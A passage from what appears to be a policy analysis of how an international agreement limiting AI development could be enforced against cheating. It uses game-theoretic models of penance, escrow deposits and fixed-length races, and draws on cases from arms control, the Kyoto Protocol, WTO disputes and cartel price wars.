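Together, the cases are a problem for anyone who plans to rely on a threat to leave. The United States stayed in the treaty that Moscow wanted to keep and left the one that Moscow may have been glad to lose. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a government's readiness to leave an agreement can deter a breach only if the other side wants the agreement to continue.

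### What carries over to AI limits

An AI agreement could resemble either case. If one government had accepted the limits reluctantly and its companies were pressing to resume, it would find leaving easy, much as the United States did in 2019. But leaving might not punish the violator, since a state that had cheated because it no longer feared a race might welcome the end of the agreement. If both governments still feared a race, the discussion after a breach might be more like the one in July 1988, when participants generally agreed that the violation was serious but nobody was eager to do what the treaty's collapse would involve.

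Delay would do more harm with AI. Washington could spend six years insisting on demolition because the radar was slow to build and did nothing until it was finished. An AI developer can train a new model in months and may start using it secretly for further research. If a government waited until after a breach to commission a study of its options, as Reagan's did, the violator could build its next system before the government acted.

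The hardest difference is that the Soviet Union could undo its breach. In September 1988, Nitze and Timbie's *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President* gave Shultz two criteria for a settlement. The Soviets had to eliminate the site's early-warning capability, and rebuilding it had to take as long as the treaty's negotiators had expected construction to take. The United States therefore insisted on demolishing the antenna buildings as well as removing the electronics, because empty buildings would have given Moscow a head start.

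A violator could meet the first criterion for an AI model by deleting it, much as a state can tear down a radar, although proving that no copy survived would be difficult. It could not fully meet the second, because its engineers would still know which methods had worked and which had failed, and could train a similar model faster and more cheaply. They might also have kept software or research results that the model had produced.

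Even a small lasting advantage can defeat a punishment that would otherwise be sufficient. In the running example with δ at 0.9, one period of racing just deters a breach, since cheating is worth 29.2 and keeping the agreement 30. Now let the violator keep an extra k in every period after restraint resumes. Cheating is then worth

4 + 0.9 × 1 + 8.1 × (3 + k) = 29.2 + 8.1k,

which exceeds 30 once k is above about 0.1. That is a thirtieth of what restraint is worth in each period. Iklé's cheat was at least back to even when it got caught, but this one would come out ahead.

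Designers of an AI agreement could reduce the problem by copying the ABM Treaty's radar rule and limiting something that has to exist before the dangerous capability does. Large data centres are the obvious candidate, since they take a long time to build and a government can shut them down or dismantle them. If inspectors found an illegal one before anybody had trained a model in it, the violator could still undo the breach almost completely.

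That would require both governments to treat construction as a breach, and Reagan's advisers could not agree on whether it was one. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs in July 1988, held that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on, because there would still be time to react while the Soviets calibrated it. That position was defensible for a radar. But if a government applied the same standard to AI and waited until the violator had a working model, the violator would already have the knowledge that the government wanted to keep from it.

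## Can the violator be made to compensate the side it wronged?

A violator can compensate the injured side by holding back while that side catches up, though it can't return what its engineers have learned. In the running example, the violator does penance by restraining for one period while the injured side races, and then both restrain again.

Economists at first doubted that such a punishment could work. In 1983 Joseph Farrell conjectured that if players could renegotiate, a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end up like a single one, which in the AI case means racing for ever. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it can secure alone, using punishments from which the punisher always profits. A reviewer of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof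 equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a three-page reply to van Damme.

### One turn each

To simplify the arithmetic, payoffs are given as averages per period, which are the discounted totals multiplied by 1 − δ. From the start of its penance, the violator gets 0 once and 3 in every later period, an average of 3δ. The injured side gets 4 once and then 3, an average of 4(1 − δ) + 3δ = 4 − δ. Permanent restraint gives each side an average of 3.

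| Possible departure from the plan | Condition that prevents it | Holds when |
|---|---|---|
| A side cheats | 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ × 3δ | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| The violator refuses its penance | 3δ ≥ 1(1 − δ) + δ × 3δ | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| The injured side holds back by itself | 4 > 3 | always |
| Both sides agree to forgive | 4 − δ > 3 for the injured side | always |

In the second row, a violator that refuses gets 1 and still owes its penance. In Farrell and Maskin's version, an injured side that holds back during the penance has itself broken the agreement. The original violator is then let off, and the two swap roles.

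The penance can grow with the offence. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, applies van Damme's idea to treaties under the name Getting-Even. Each country cooperates unless it has cheated less often than the others, so a country that cheats for 20 periods must do 20 periods of penance. In the running example, each period of hidden racing raises the violator's payoff by 1, and each period of penance lowers it by 3. If the breach stays hidden for n periods and the penance also lasts n periods, the violator gains nothing overall by cheating when 3δⁿ is at least 1. At δ = 0.9, that allows for up to ten hidden periods. The same inequality limits how much the injured side can demand, because a violator facing more than ten periods of penance would rather race for ever.

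Penance also deals with part of the problem that Krasnoyarsk raised. The lasting advantage per period needed to make cheating worthwhile rises from about 0.1 after a mutual race to about 0.2 after a penance. Penance should also shrink the advantage itself, since by the end each side has raced alone for the same time. The drawback is that solo racing happens twice, and both sides return to restraint with more capable systems than they had before.

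Standing still is also a serious risk for the violator if the injured side might win the whole contest by racing alone for one period. Suppose the injured side has a chance w of winning outright during the penance, after which the violator gets nothing. At δ = 0.9, penance is worth 27 to the violator without this risk and 27(1 − w) with it. Racing forever is worth 10, so the violator should submit unless w is above 63 percent. Few governments would accept a risk anywhere near that high, which suggests that the payoff for permanent defeat should be far below 0. Penance is more plausible if a period is short and neither side is close to a decisive breakthrough.

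### Do people accept a turn of being exploited?

Penance wastes less than mutual racing, which matters when breaches can happen by accident. In each period of the running example, the two sides together get 6 from restraint, 4 from penance and 2 from racing.

*It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) compares penance, which it calls Payback, with grim trigger in an earlier experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed their choices. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had. In one version, cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, and the computer reversed one move in eight. Two players who both used penance could expect 38.8 in total. Two players using grim trigger could expect only 19.6, because the first accident ended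 cooperation for good. Without accidents, both strategies were worth 48.

Penance also required less patience than grim trigger in every version with accidents, and the same amount in the version without them. In the version where cooperation was hardest, the discount factor had to be at least 0.85 for penance and 0.91 for grim trigger. The experiment used 0.875, so of the two, only penance was an equilibrium in that version.

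The evidence that people use penance is weaker. When Bigoni and colleagues compared twelve strategies, they estimated that between 7 and 17 percent of players used it, depending on the version. The share rose to between 29 and 44 percent when they compared penance with only three other strategies and left out tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move). But penance and tit-for-tat fitted the data about equally well, so many of those players may have been copying their partners rather than trying to make amends.

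### A side too frightened to collect

Van Damme's result depends on the injured side preferring to race while the violator holds back (T) over mutual restraint (C). A government worried about the danger of racing may instead prefer mutual restraint.

Suppose the violator is bold and has the usual payoffs, while the injured side is fearful. Like the violator, the injured side values mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 1 and being left behind at 0, but it values racing alone at only 2. Its average payoff from the start of a penance is 2(1 − δ) + 3δ = 2 + δ, which is below 3. With δ at 0.9, the total discounted payoff from the penance is 27 for the violator and 29 for the injured side, compared with 30 for each from forgiveness. Both sides prefer forgiveness, so they abandon the penance. A longer penance makes things worse, because the injured side loses another 1 in every extra period.

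The fearful side would still race if the violator kept racing, since 1 is better than 0. But penance requires it to race against a rival that has stopped, and it won't do that. The bold side knows this, so it can expect to cheat, apologise and collect 31.

The bold side would happily race during a penance, so the agreement's punishment works only against the fearful side, which has no reason to cheat.

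A fearful government might still accept a smaller reward of the same kind. For example, it could raise its own limit a little during the penance without developing AI as fast as possible. This would help only if a modest lead were worth the modest extra danger, and for some governments no increase in speed would be worth the danger.

### Compensation without racing

The violator could instead give something up, for example by accepting a lower computing limit, while the injured side continues its own restraint. The injured side would gain ground on its rival, and there would be less dangerous development in the world, so even a fearful government should like the result.

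The violator might also surrender chips. The injured side could use them commercially within its own limits, and the violator would need time to replace them before it could race at full speed again.

Disclosure is the form of compensation that most directly addresses what the violator gained. If the violator hands over its methods and results, the injured side can catch up without doing a risky training run. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether the violator had withheld its best results, and a fearful government may not want a dangerous technique to spread to a second country. Disclosure alone is also a restorative response in Iklé's sense, since a violator that gets caught only ends up level with the side it wronged.

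Extra inspection compensates the wronged side in a different way, by taking away some of the violator's secrecy and shortening the time that its next breach could stay hidden. The other forms of compensation depend on it too, because a lower limit means little for a state just caught exceeding a higher one unless somebody can check compliance.

Money is the easiest form of compensation to analyse. Suppose that after a breach both sides return to restraint and the violator pays the injured side 2. The injured side gets 5 in that period, so it has good reason to insist on the payment, however much it fears racing. A payment therefore meets the reward condition, which requires that the injured side do at least as well during the punishment as before.

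Compensation doesn't meet the lever condition, which requires the violator to do worse whatever it chooses. While the injured side restrains itself and waits for its money, the violator can refuse to pay and keep racing, for a payoff of 4. It can likewise ignore a lower limit, keep its chips or shut out inspectors.

If both sides are bold, the threat of penance can enforce a compensation payment. One period of penance lowers the violator's payoff by 3 and raises the injured side's by 1, so both would prefer a payment between 1 and 3 to the penance. With δ at 0.9, a payment above about 1.1 is enough to deter a breach. Two bold governments could therefore settle in cash and avoid the danger of carrying out the penance.

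A fearful side has much less leverage to demand compensation, because penance would hurt it too. It might still get something by bargaining, because penance would hurt the violator more. In Miller and Watson's model of talks, with equal bargaining power, the fearful side would collect a payment of 1, half of what a bold side would get, assuming the violator would actually do penance if the talks failed. Even with that payment, cheating would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 29 = 30.1 to the violator, just enough to make it worthwhile.

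Lenders have a similar problem with governments, which no court can easily force to repay. Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, describe lending between sovereign parties in which the only punishments are changes in future payments. These punishments survive renegotiation, and both sides keep to the arrangement because they expect to gain enough from continuing it. But a lender can withhold money from a bad borrower at little cost to itself, while the injured side in an AI agreement can punish mainly by giving up its own restraint, which a fearful government doesn't want to do.

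### Kyoto's 1.3-to-1 rule

A major treaty has used a lower limit as a penalty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol*, which the members adopted in 2005, a country that exceeded its cap would lose 1.3 tonnes of its next period's allowance for every excess tonne. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back within its limits, and it could not sell emission permits until a committee restored its right to do so.

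The extra 30 percent was a kind of interest, equal to about 5.4 percent a year over five years. A government that discounted the future more steeply than that would gain by overshooting now, even if it fully intended to make the extra cuts later. The other members would have gained from those cuts, much as an injured side gains from penance.

The rule was weak because nobody could make the violator carry out the cuts. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, objected that countries would essentially have to punish themselves. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, described how a country could avoid doing so. Its cap for the next period required its consent, so it could hold out for a generous one and face only what Barrett calls a "phantom" penalty. Or it could accept a strict cap, miss it again and carry the debt forward indefinitely. The rule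 also wasn't legally binding, because the members never passed the amendment needed to make it so.

Holding out for better terms had already worked once. After the United States refused to ratify the protocol, Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb.

The ban on selling permits was the only part that other members could impose. But a country far over its cap has few permits to sell, so the ban would have little effect on it. If a major seller broke the rules, banning it would raise the price for every country that needed to buy permits, and Barrett doubted that the buyers would accept that.

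The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, repeated a further warning from Barrett that countries that couldn't easily meet their commitments might leave. Canada later left the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to keep its emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 percent above that target. According to the UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), Canada gave notice on December 15, 2011 and ceased to be a member exactly a year later. That was 16 days before the first period ended, so Canada never had a second-period allowance that could be cut.

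Canada probably left for reasons other than the penalty. Compliance had become far more expensive, the government had changed, and the oil-producing provinces were fiercely opposed. But the make-up rule gave Canada no reason to stay, since leaving cancelled the debt.

An AI agreement could easily end up with the same rule. A side that exceeded its computing limit would have to stay below the following year's limit by 1.3 times the excess. Negotiators could close one of Kyoto's loopholes by fixing future limits from the start, so that the violator couldn't bargain for a higher one before serving its penalty. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol, the more successful treaty protecting the ozone layer, made its cuts permanent, while Kyoto's lasted only five years. But limits on AI may need frequent revision as the technology changes, and each revision would give the violator another chance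 to bargain.

### How the World Trade Organization gets countries to pay

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a better record because the injured country doesn't have to wait for the violator to punish itself. Under Article 22 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, a country that loses a case and fails to comply can offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. Compensation is voluntary, and both countries have to agree on it. If they can't, the injured country can ask for authorisation to retaliate by raising its own tariffs against the violator by an amount that matches the harm.

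Barrett contrasts Kyoto with a dispute over American steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the European Union won a WTO case against them. When the United States kept the tariffs, the EU prepared its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had been closely contested in the previous presidential election. The EU's tariffs were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before the next election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before then, so the EU never had to carry out its threat.

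Compensation is easier to get when retaliation is the alternative. After Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and got permission to retaliate, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. Brazil held off on retaliating, and the United States kept most of its subsidies for the time being. Like the cash settlement between two bold sides, the payment left both better off than retaliation would have.

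Tariffs also raise prices for consumers in the country that imposes them, so Barrett slightly overstates the case in saying that this kind of retaliation harms only the target. Still, that country's producers usually welcome the protection, so its government may gain politically from carrying out the threat. The system's worse fault, which Barrett acknowledges, is delay. The United States benefited from its steel tariffs for well over a year before it faced any penalty. A similar delay in an AI agreement could last longer than it takes to develop several models.

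Trade retaliation can also be limited to the violator. Europe can close its market to American oranges and leave everyone else's trade alone, but a government that retaliates by racing to develop AI exposes itself to the danger as well as its rival. It would have to retaliate in another way, such as through sanctions or sabotage, or take possession of the compensation before any breach occurs.

### Paying before the breach

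The two sides could place assets in escrow with a custodian who releases them only under agreed conditions. If one side cheats, the custodian gives its deposit to the other. Both then return to restraint, and the violator posts a new deposit. Escrow provides the missing means of enforcement because the violator loses the asset whether it cooperates or not.

In the running example, a violator gains 1 by cheating and loses a deposit worth D one period later. With δ at 0.9, D has to be at least 1.1 to deter cheating, or about a third of what a period of restraint is worth. If a breach has an even chance of being detected, the deposit has to double to 2.2. The injured side doesn't have to race, so the deposit works equally well for a fearful government.

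When the forfeited deposit goes to the injured side, one government's loss is the other's gain, so no offer to cancel the transfer can make both better off. If the custodian instead destroyed the deposit or gave it to charity, the two governments would have a reason to stop the forfeiture and divide the deposit between them.

Once a violator has forfeited its whole deposit, it has nothing more to lose and could refuse to post a new one and go on racing. The custodian could hold a larger deposit and pay out part of it for every period the breach continues. But if the injured side would rather wait than race, as in the game of chicken, the deposit has to outweigh the benefit of racing alone forever. In the running example, racing alone forever is worth 40 and continued restraint is worth 30, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 10, or over three periods of restraint. For two governments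 competing for the lead in AI, that could be an enormous sum.

The owner also must not be able to seize the assets back, so they can't be held on its own territory. Chips are an attractive deposit because neither side can use them while they are in storage, which slows development. But they lose value quickly, and because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, a deposit that might deliver thousands of American chips to China would be hard to defend in Washington. Money or gold would be simpler, as long as both governments trusted a third country to hold it and to hand it over despite pressure from the loser.

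A side that stands to collect its rival's deposit also has a reason to allege cheating. A false alarm would cost an innocent government its deposit, whereas under a system of penalties between friends it might lead only to an awkward conversation. The two sides would therefore need to agree on what counts as proof. They may also ask for looser limits if the penalty is heavy. Barrett warns that countries facing real enforcement often negotiate weaker obligations.

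Canada's exit from Kyoto suggests that the duty to compensate should also survive withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties frees a departing state from future duties but preserves obligations already created while carrying out the treaty. UNFCCC's note on Canada found it unclear what that meant for Kyoto, which did not address the point. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a departing state explicitly still owes the financial obligations it built up as a member. An AI agreement could include the same clause and let the custodian keep the deposit after a state leaves for at least as long as inspectors might need to uncover a breach from before its departure.

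## How long should a period of renewed racing last?

If the two governments can't arrange a deposit or a penance, the injured side can still threaten to race for a fixed time and then stop. The race has to last long enough to cancel what a violator gains by cheating. But every extra period of racing endangers both sides. Some races will also start by mistake, because monitoring that can catch cheating will also produce false alarms.

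### Price wars without cheats

Economists worked out this trade-off for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm agrees to produce less than it would like, which keeps the price up. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it also depends on demand, which varies at random, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or only that demand fell.

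The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger and a long enough war, the added risk outweighs the added profit, so nobody cheats. Price wars still happen, because a drop in demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger.

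In Green and Porter's model, every firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand is to blame. They start a price war anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, none of them would have a reason to hold back output the rest of the time.

The paper illustrates the model with a trade association that publishes prices every week. If the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars.

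### From prices to AI limits

Suppose two governments are restraining AI development. At the end of each period, both see whether there has been an alarm, such as a satellite image of an unexplained data centre. Let f be the chance of an alarm when neither side has cheated, and d the chance when one has. After an alarm, both race for k periods and then return to restraint.

Let V be the total value to each side when both are restraining, and W the total value at the start of a race. Then

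V = C + δ[(1 − f)V + fW]

W = R(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏV.

An alarm costs each side V − W. Solving the two equations gives

V − W = (1 − δᵏ)(C − R) / (1 − δ + δf(1 − δᵏ)).

A side that cheats for one period gains T − C immediately. It also raises the chance of an alarm from f to d, and it would feel the cost one period later. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

T − C ≤ δ(d − f)(1 − δᵏ)(C − R) / (1 − δ + δf(1 − δᵏ)).

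In the running example, the left side is 1. With perfect monitoring (f = 0 and d = 1) and δ at 0.9, a one-period race makes the right side 1.8, the figure from the earlier discussion of Pearce. If monitoring is poor, with f = 0.05 and d = 0.4, the right side falls to 0.60 for a one-period race, which is too little, but is 1.10 for a two-period race, which is enough.

Neither side then cheats, but false alarms still start races. On average, 20 periods of restraint pass before a false alarm, and two periods of racing follow, so two honest governments race about 9 percent of the time. If each period of racing carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance over a hundred periods, about nine of them spent racing, is roughly 17 percent.

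That is a high risk for an agreement that both sides keep, but the alternatives are worse. Racing for all hundred periods would bring an 87 percent chance of catastrophe. Under grim trigger the chance would be about 78 percent, because the first false alarm would start a race that never ended.

### What the hazard does to the calculation

The deterrence condition omits the risk of catastrophe. To include it, we assume that the payoffs in the table don't already account for it and that a catastrophe reduces every later payoff to zero. Each side then loses about 4.3 from a two-period race instead of 3.5, so the threat deters more strongly.

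A violator that races alone may also risk a catastrophe. If that risk is at least 1 percent per period, one period of racing is enough to deter cheating, instead of the two needed before. Two honest governments would then race about 5 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe over a hundred periods would fall from about 17 to 9 percent.

This strengthens deterrence but makes the punishment less credible. If a race does more harm to each side, each has more to gain by agreeing to call it off. The injured side may even prefer to hold back while its rival races. When the future is worth about 28, each extra percentage point of risk lowers a side's payoff by about a quarter of a point, while racing against a rival that is also racing gains 1. Once the second racer adds about four percentage points of risk per period, the injured side does better by holding back, and the game becomes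 chicken again.

### Better alarms or longer races

The quality of monitoring matters more than any other number in the condition. With the running example's payoffs, δ at 0.9 and the hazard left out again, the shortest race that deters cheating varies as follows:

| Chance of a false alarm (f) | Chance of an alarm after cheating (d) | Shortest race that deters | Share of time that honest sides race |
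|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1 period | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 2 periods | 9% |
| 5% | 20% | 6 periods | 23% |
| 5% | 10% | none | – |
| 1% | 40% | 2 periods | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 4 periods | 4% |

If cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to 10 percent, even the threat of a permanent race fails to deter it. A violator would probably escape an alarm, and it has less to lose because false alarms keep interrupting restraint.

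The two governments can also choose how much evidence counts as an alarm. Suppose a stricter standard cuts false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent but also cuts the chance of catching a cheat from 40 percent to 20 percent. They then need a four-period race instead of a two-period one, but they start it so rarely that they race 4 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. Cartel theory supports a similar approach. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that the best arrangements that treat firms alike use only two levels of output in any contingency, so the firms never punish weaker evidence with a milder price war.

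Talking can lower f by clearing up misunderstandings, as it did for the Sugar Institute's refiners, but it also lowers d whenever others accept a cheater's excuse.

A looser agreement can also shorten the races. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel of this kind produces more than the monopoly level, giving up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. Suppose that a very strict limit on AI doubled the temptation to cheat, raising T − C to 2, without making restraint any more valuable. With alarm rates of 5 and 40 percent, deterrence would then require a five-period race instead of a two-period one, and honest governments would spend a fifth of their time racing.

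### Did price wars hold a railway cartel together?

The best-known test of this theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Albert Fink, who ran it, announced an official rate. According to a 2022 MIT lecture by the economist Ellison, Fink had workers count the grain cars leaving Chicago. So each railway knew how much the others were carrying, but not whether they were giving secret discounts.

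Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether changes in demand and cost could explain the prices. The switching explanation fitted the data much better. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railways cooperated and 16 cents during price wars. Changes in cost are unlikely to explain one case in which the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in one week and later recovered.

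Estimates of how often the cartel's members fought differ. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that the cartel was stable in 75 percent of weeks by Porter's estimate, but in only 62 percent based on press reports.

A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would produce much the same switching between high and low prices, so the switching doesn't show that the price wars were punishments. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore examined what triggered the wars and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Price wars came in long, unbroken stretches. They were more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic or after total traffic had been unexpectedly high, both possible signs of secret discounts.

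But the statistical evidence for these triggers was marginal, and the triggers were too weak to deter cheating. In his lecture, Ellison said that a railway could have gained about ten percentage points of market share by cheating while raising the chance of a price war by only a few points. He also found signs that some railways did cheat. Fink may have been too slow to punish, or he may have used a better signal that the surviving data don't capture. It is hard to tell with only 8 to 11 price wars to study.

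Later work disagrees about what caused the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh found that unstable periods followed unexpected movements in New York grain prices rather than unusual market shares, which fits the idea that price wars can break out when nobody has cheated. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, thinks that the railways did cheat and that the wars were breakdowns of the cartel. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the breakdowns to the railways' debt and notes that a cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, had none in the same period.

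So the railways show that rivals can return to cooperation after each of several fights, but they are weaker evidence that the fighting deterred cheating.

Levenstein had better evidence of motives in the bromine industry, because the makers of this chemical, which was used in medicines, left letters and internal memos. They had six price wars between 1885 and 1914. She attributes two mainly to poor monitoring, and these lasted 12 and 6 weeks. The other four were mainly about bargaining, usually because a firm wanted a larger share or better terms, and lasted between 21 and 201 weeks. She calls the monitoring wars short and mild, although the price fell by 43 percent in one of them.

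These firms' letters show that threats of price wars gave them a strong reason to cooperate throughout. But as they gained experience, they collected more information about one another and found other punishments, so they had to carry out the threats less often.

### From cartels to treaties

The international relations scholars George Downs and David Rocke brought limited punishments into the theory of treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), a state responds to a violation by suspending the treaty for a set number of periods. The violator must lose at least as much from the suspension as it gained from the violation, but the punishment doesn't have to match the violation itself or the harm it caused.

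In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of only two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

They use this result to explain why states usually comply with treaties even though they rarely punish violations. In their view, most treaties ask states to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway. SALT II, for example, let both superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent. An agreement to hold back AI would demand much more, because both governments would be giving up something they badly wanted. A good record of compliance with shallower treaties therefore gives little reason to expect compliance with this one.

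The 1920s naval treaty between the United States, Japan and others was more ambitious, and states violated it often. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about. In terms of the condition, d was low and an alarm often brought no response.

Downs and Rocke had also simulated arms races directly in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. Each state responds to its rival's last build-up with one of its own, or follows a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. The states have a biased view of each other's behaviour. Downs and Rocke note that bargaining through actions becomes almost impossible with a larger bias than they assumed.

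Downs and colleagues quote their opponents' worry that a single retaliation may start "a long echo of alternating retaliations". A race with a fixed end date could prevent that. Neither government would have to decide when the other had suffered enough, and neither would mistake the last weeks of a punishment for a new offence. But both sides would have to be able to stop the race on the agreed date.

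### Capability does not fall back

Two governments that stop racing still have everything they built, whereas when a price war ends, the firms raise their prices and the industry is back where it started.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, systems ahead of the safety threshold remain dangerous even if nobody improves them further. Suppose that both sides start at the threshold, which rises half as fast as a racing side advances. After a race of two periods, they have to stop completely for two periods before the threshold catches up. If the threshold rises only a quarter as fast as a racing side advances, they have to stop for six.

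If each two-period race is followed by a two-period halt, and the 2 percent hazard applies throughout both, the governments are in danger for a sixth of the time instead of an eleventh. Over a hundred periods, the chance of catastrophe rises from the earlier estimate of roughly 17 percent to roughly 29 percent, even though they race no longer than before.

A long race may also fail to end. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, two sides that are level with each other stop if they are only a little above the safety threshold. If they are too far above it, they keep racing, because a halt would mean a long wait in danger without any growth in profits. Two governments that planned to race for four periods might therefore no longer want to stop when those periods were over.

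For cartels, rare but long price wars may be better than frequent short ones. The opposite may be true for AI, because each further period of uninterrupted racing starts from a more dangerous position than the last. The best balance between length and frequency depends on how quickly the danger grows with capability, which nobody knows.

### A race can change who leads

In Green and Porter's model, firms come out of a price war in the same relative positions, but AI developers might come out of a race in different ones. Suppose one side expects to gain a lead in the race that will be worth an extra 0.47 in every later period of restraint. This is less than a sixth of what restraint is worth in each period, but it is enough to offset everything that side loses in a two-period race. If the lead were worth more, that side would have a reason to want an alarm.

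Such a government could treat weak evidence as proof of cheating, or do something suspicious hoping its rival would react. The race would then resemble Levenstein's bargaining wars, which dragged on because a firm was fighting for better terms. Fixing the length in advance wouldn't help much if the side pulling ahead refused to stop.

The shorter the race, the less it can change who leads. But a period in this calculation lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and respond. If that takes three months, two periods of racing last half a year. If it takes a year, they last two years, which could easily decide the contest. Faster detection would therefore shorten the punishment in calendar time even if the number of periods stayed the same.

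### Racing over an alarm that both sides think is false

A race that harms both sides fails weak renegotiation-proofness, however short it is. In the example with two periods of racing, each side would gain about 3.5 by ignoring the alarm and continuing restraint. Pearce's concept is more favourable to the threat, because a one-period race would not deter cheating and the two sides can't settle for a gentler punishment of the same kind.

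False alarms increase the pressure to forgive. After a proven breach, the injured side is angry, and the violator has gained something that the punishment should take away. But if the agreement is working, neither government cheats, and both know it. They would have to start a dangerous race over an accusation that neither believed, only so that both would expect the next accusation to lead to punishment.

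Firms in a cartel may be able to carry out a punishment after a false alarm because a few weeks of low prices cost them only money. Yared (2010) extends the idea to war between states. In his model, war punishes earlier failures to bargain peacefully, and the threat of war supports peaceful bargaining only if some wars actually happen. Governments do sometimes fight to protect their reputations, but it is much harder to imagine one risking global catastrophe because a rule required it to respond to a false alarm, such as a satellite photograph already found to show a warehouse.

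Green and Porter assume that firms in a cartel can't punish one member separately, because they all sell the same product in the same market. An alarm about a breach of AI restraint would usually point to one country. The other could then demand inspections or a penance from the suspect, and the two would need to resume racing only if the suspect refused.

### Raising the limit by a fixed step

The two governments could also make the race smaller. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI model and raises the cap in gradual steps as the risks come under control. The same mechanism could serve as a punishment. After an alarm, the cap would rise by a fixed amount for a fixed time and then return to its old level.

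A milder punishment has to last longer, though. If both sides get 2 per period under the raised cap, instead of the 1 they would get from full racing, the loss from each period of punishment falls from 2 to 1. With δ at 0.9 and alarm probabilities of 5 and 40 percent, the raised cap then has to stay in place for five periods to deter cheating, and honest governments spend a fifth of their time under it.

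The total danger falls only if the hazard under the raised cap is below about 0.9 percent per period, less than half the 2 percent of full racing. Whether a modest step achieves this depends on why governments dislike racing. If they dislike mostly the expense, a raised cap could impose much of it with little of the danger. But making the race safer also makes it a weaker punishment for governments that mostly fear the danger. The violator may not see a raised cap as a punishment at all, since it cheated to use more computing power than the agreement allowed.

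Returning to the old cap wouldn't fully reverse a temporary increase, because both sides would keep the models they had trained in the meantime. Finke also points out that a cap on computing doesn't stop progress, because better algorithms and data let developers do more within it. To offset the increase, the agreement could temporarily cut the cap below its normal level afterward, which would give safety research time to catch up.

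The timing could favour one side. A country with idle data centres can use a higher cap immediately, while its rival may have to build new ones. Finke cites estimates that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A three-month increase would therefore benefit whichever side had spare capacity, and would give companies in both countries a reason to stockpile chips for the next alarm. A year-long increase would give both sides time to build. But Finke assumes that the United States leads China by only about seven months, and the gap may have narrowed since, so a year is also long enough for China to take the lead.

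## Why might small violations go unanswered when a large one would not?

Few governments would start even a short race of fixed length to punish a rival for using 5 percent more computing power than the agreement allowed. A violator can take advantage of this by cheating a little at a time.

Nuclear strategists have studied a similar difficulty since the 1950s. They call it the stability–instability paradox, and usually trace it to Glenn Snyder's essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror" (1965). If each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither will start a nuclear war. But each knows that the other won't start one over a border clash, so the nuclear threat does little to prevent border clashes.

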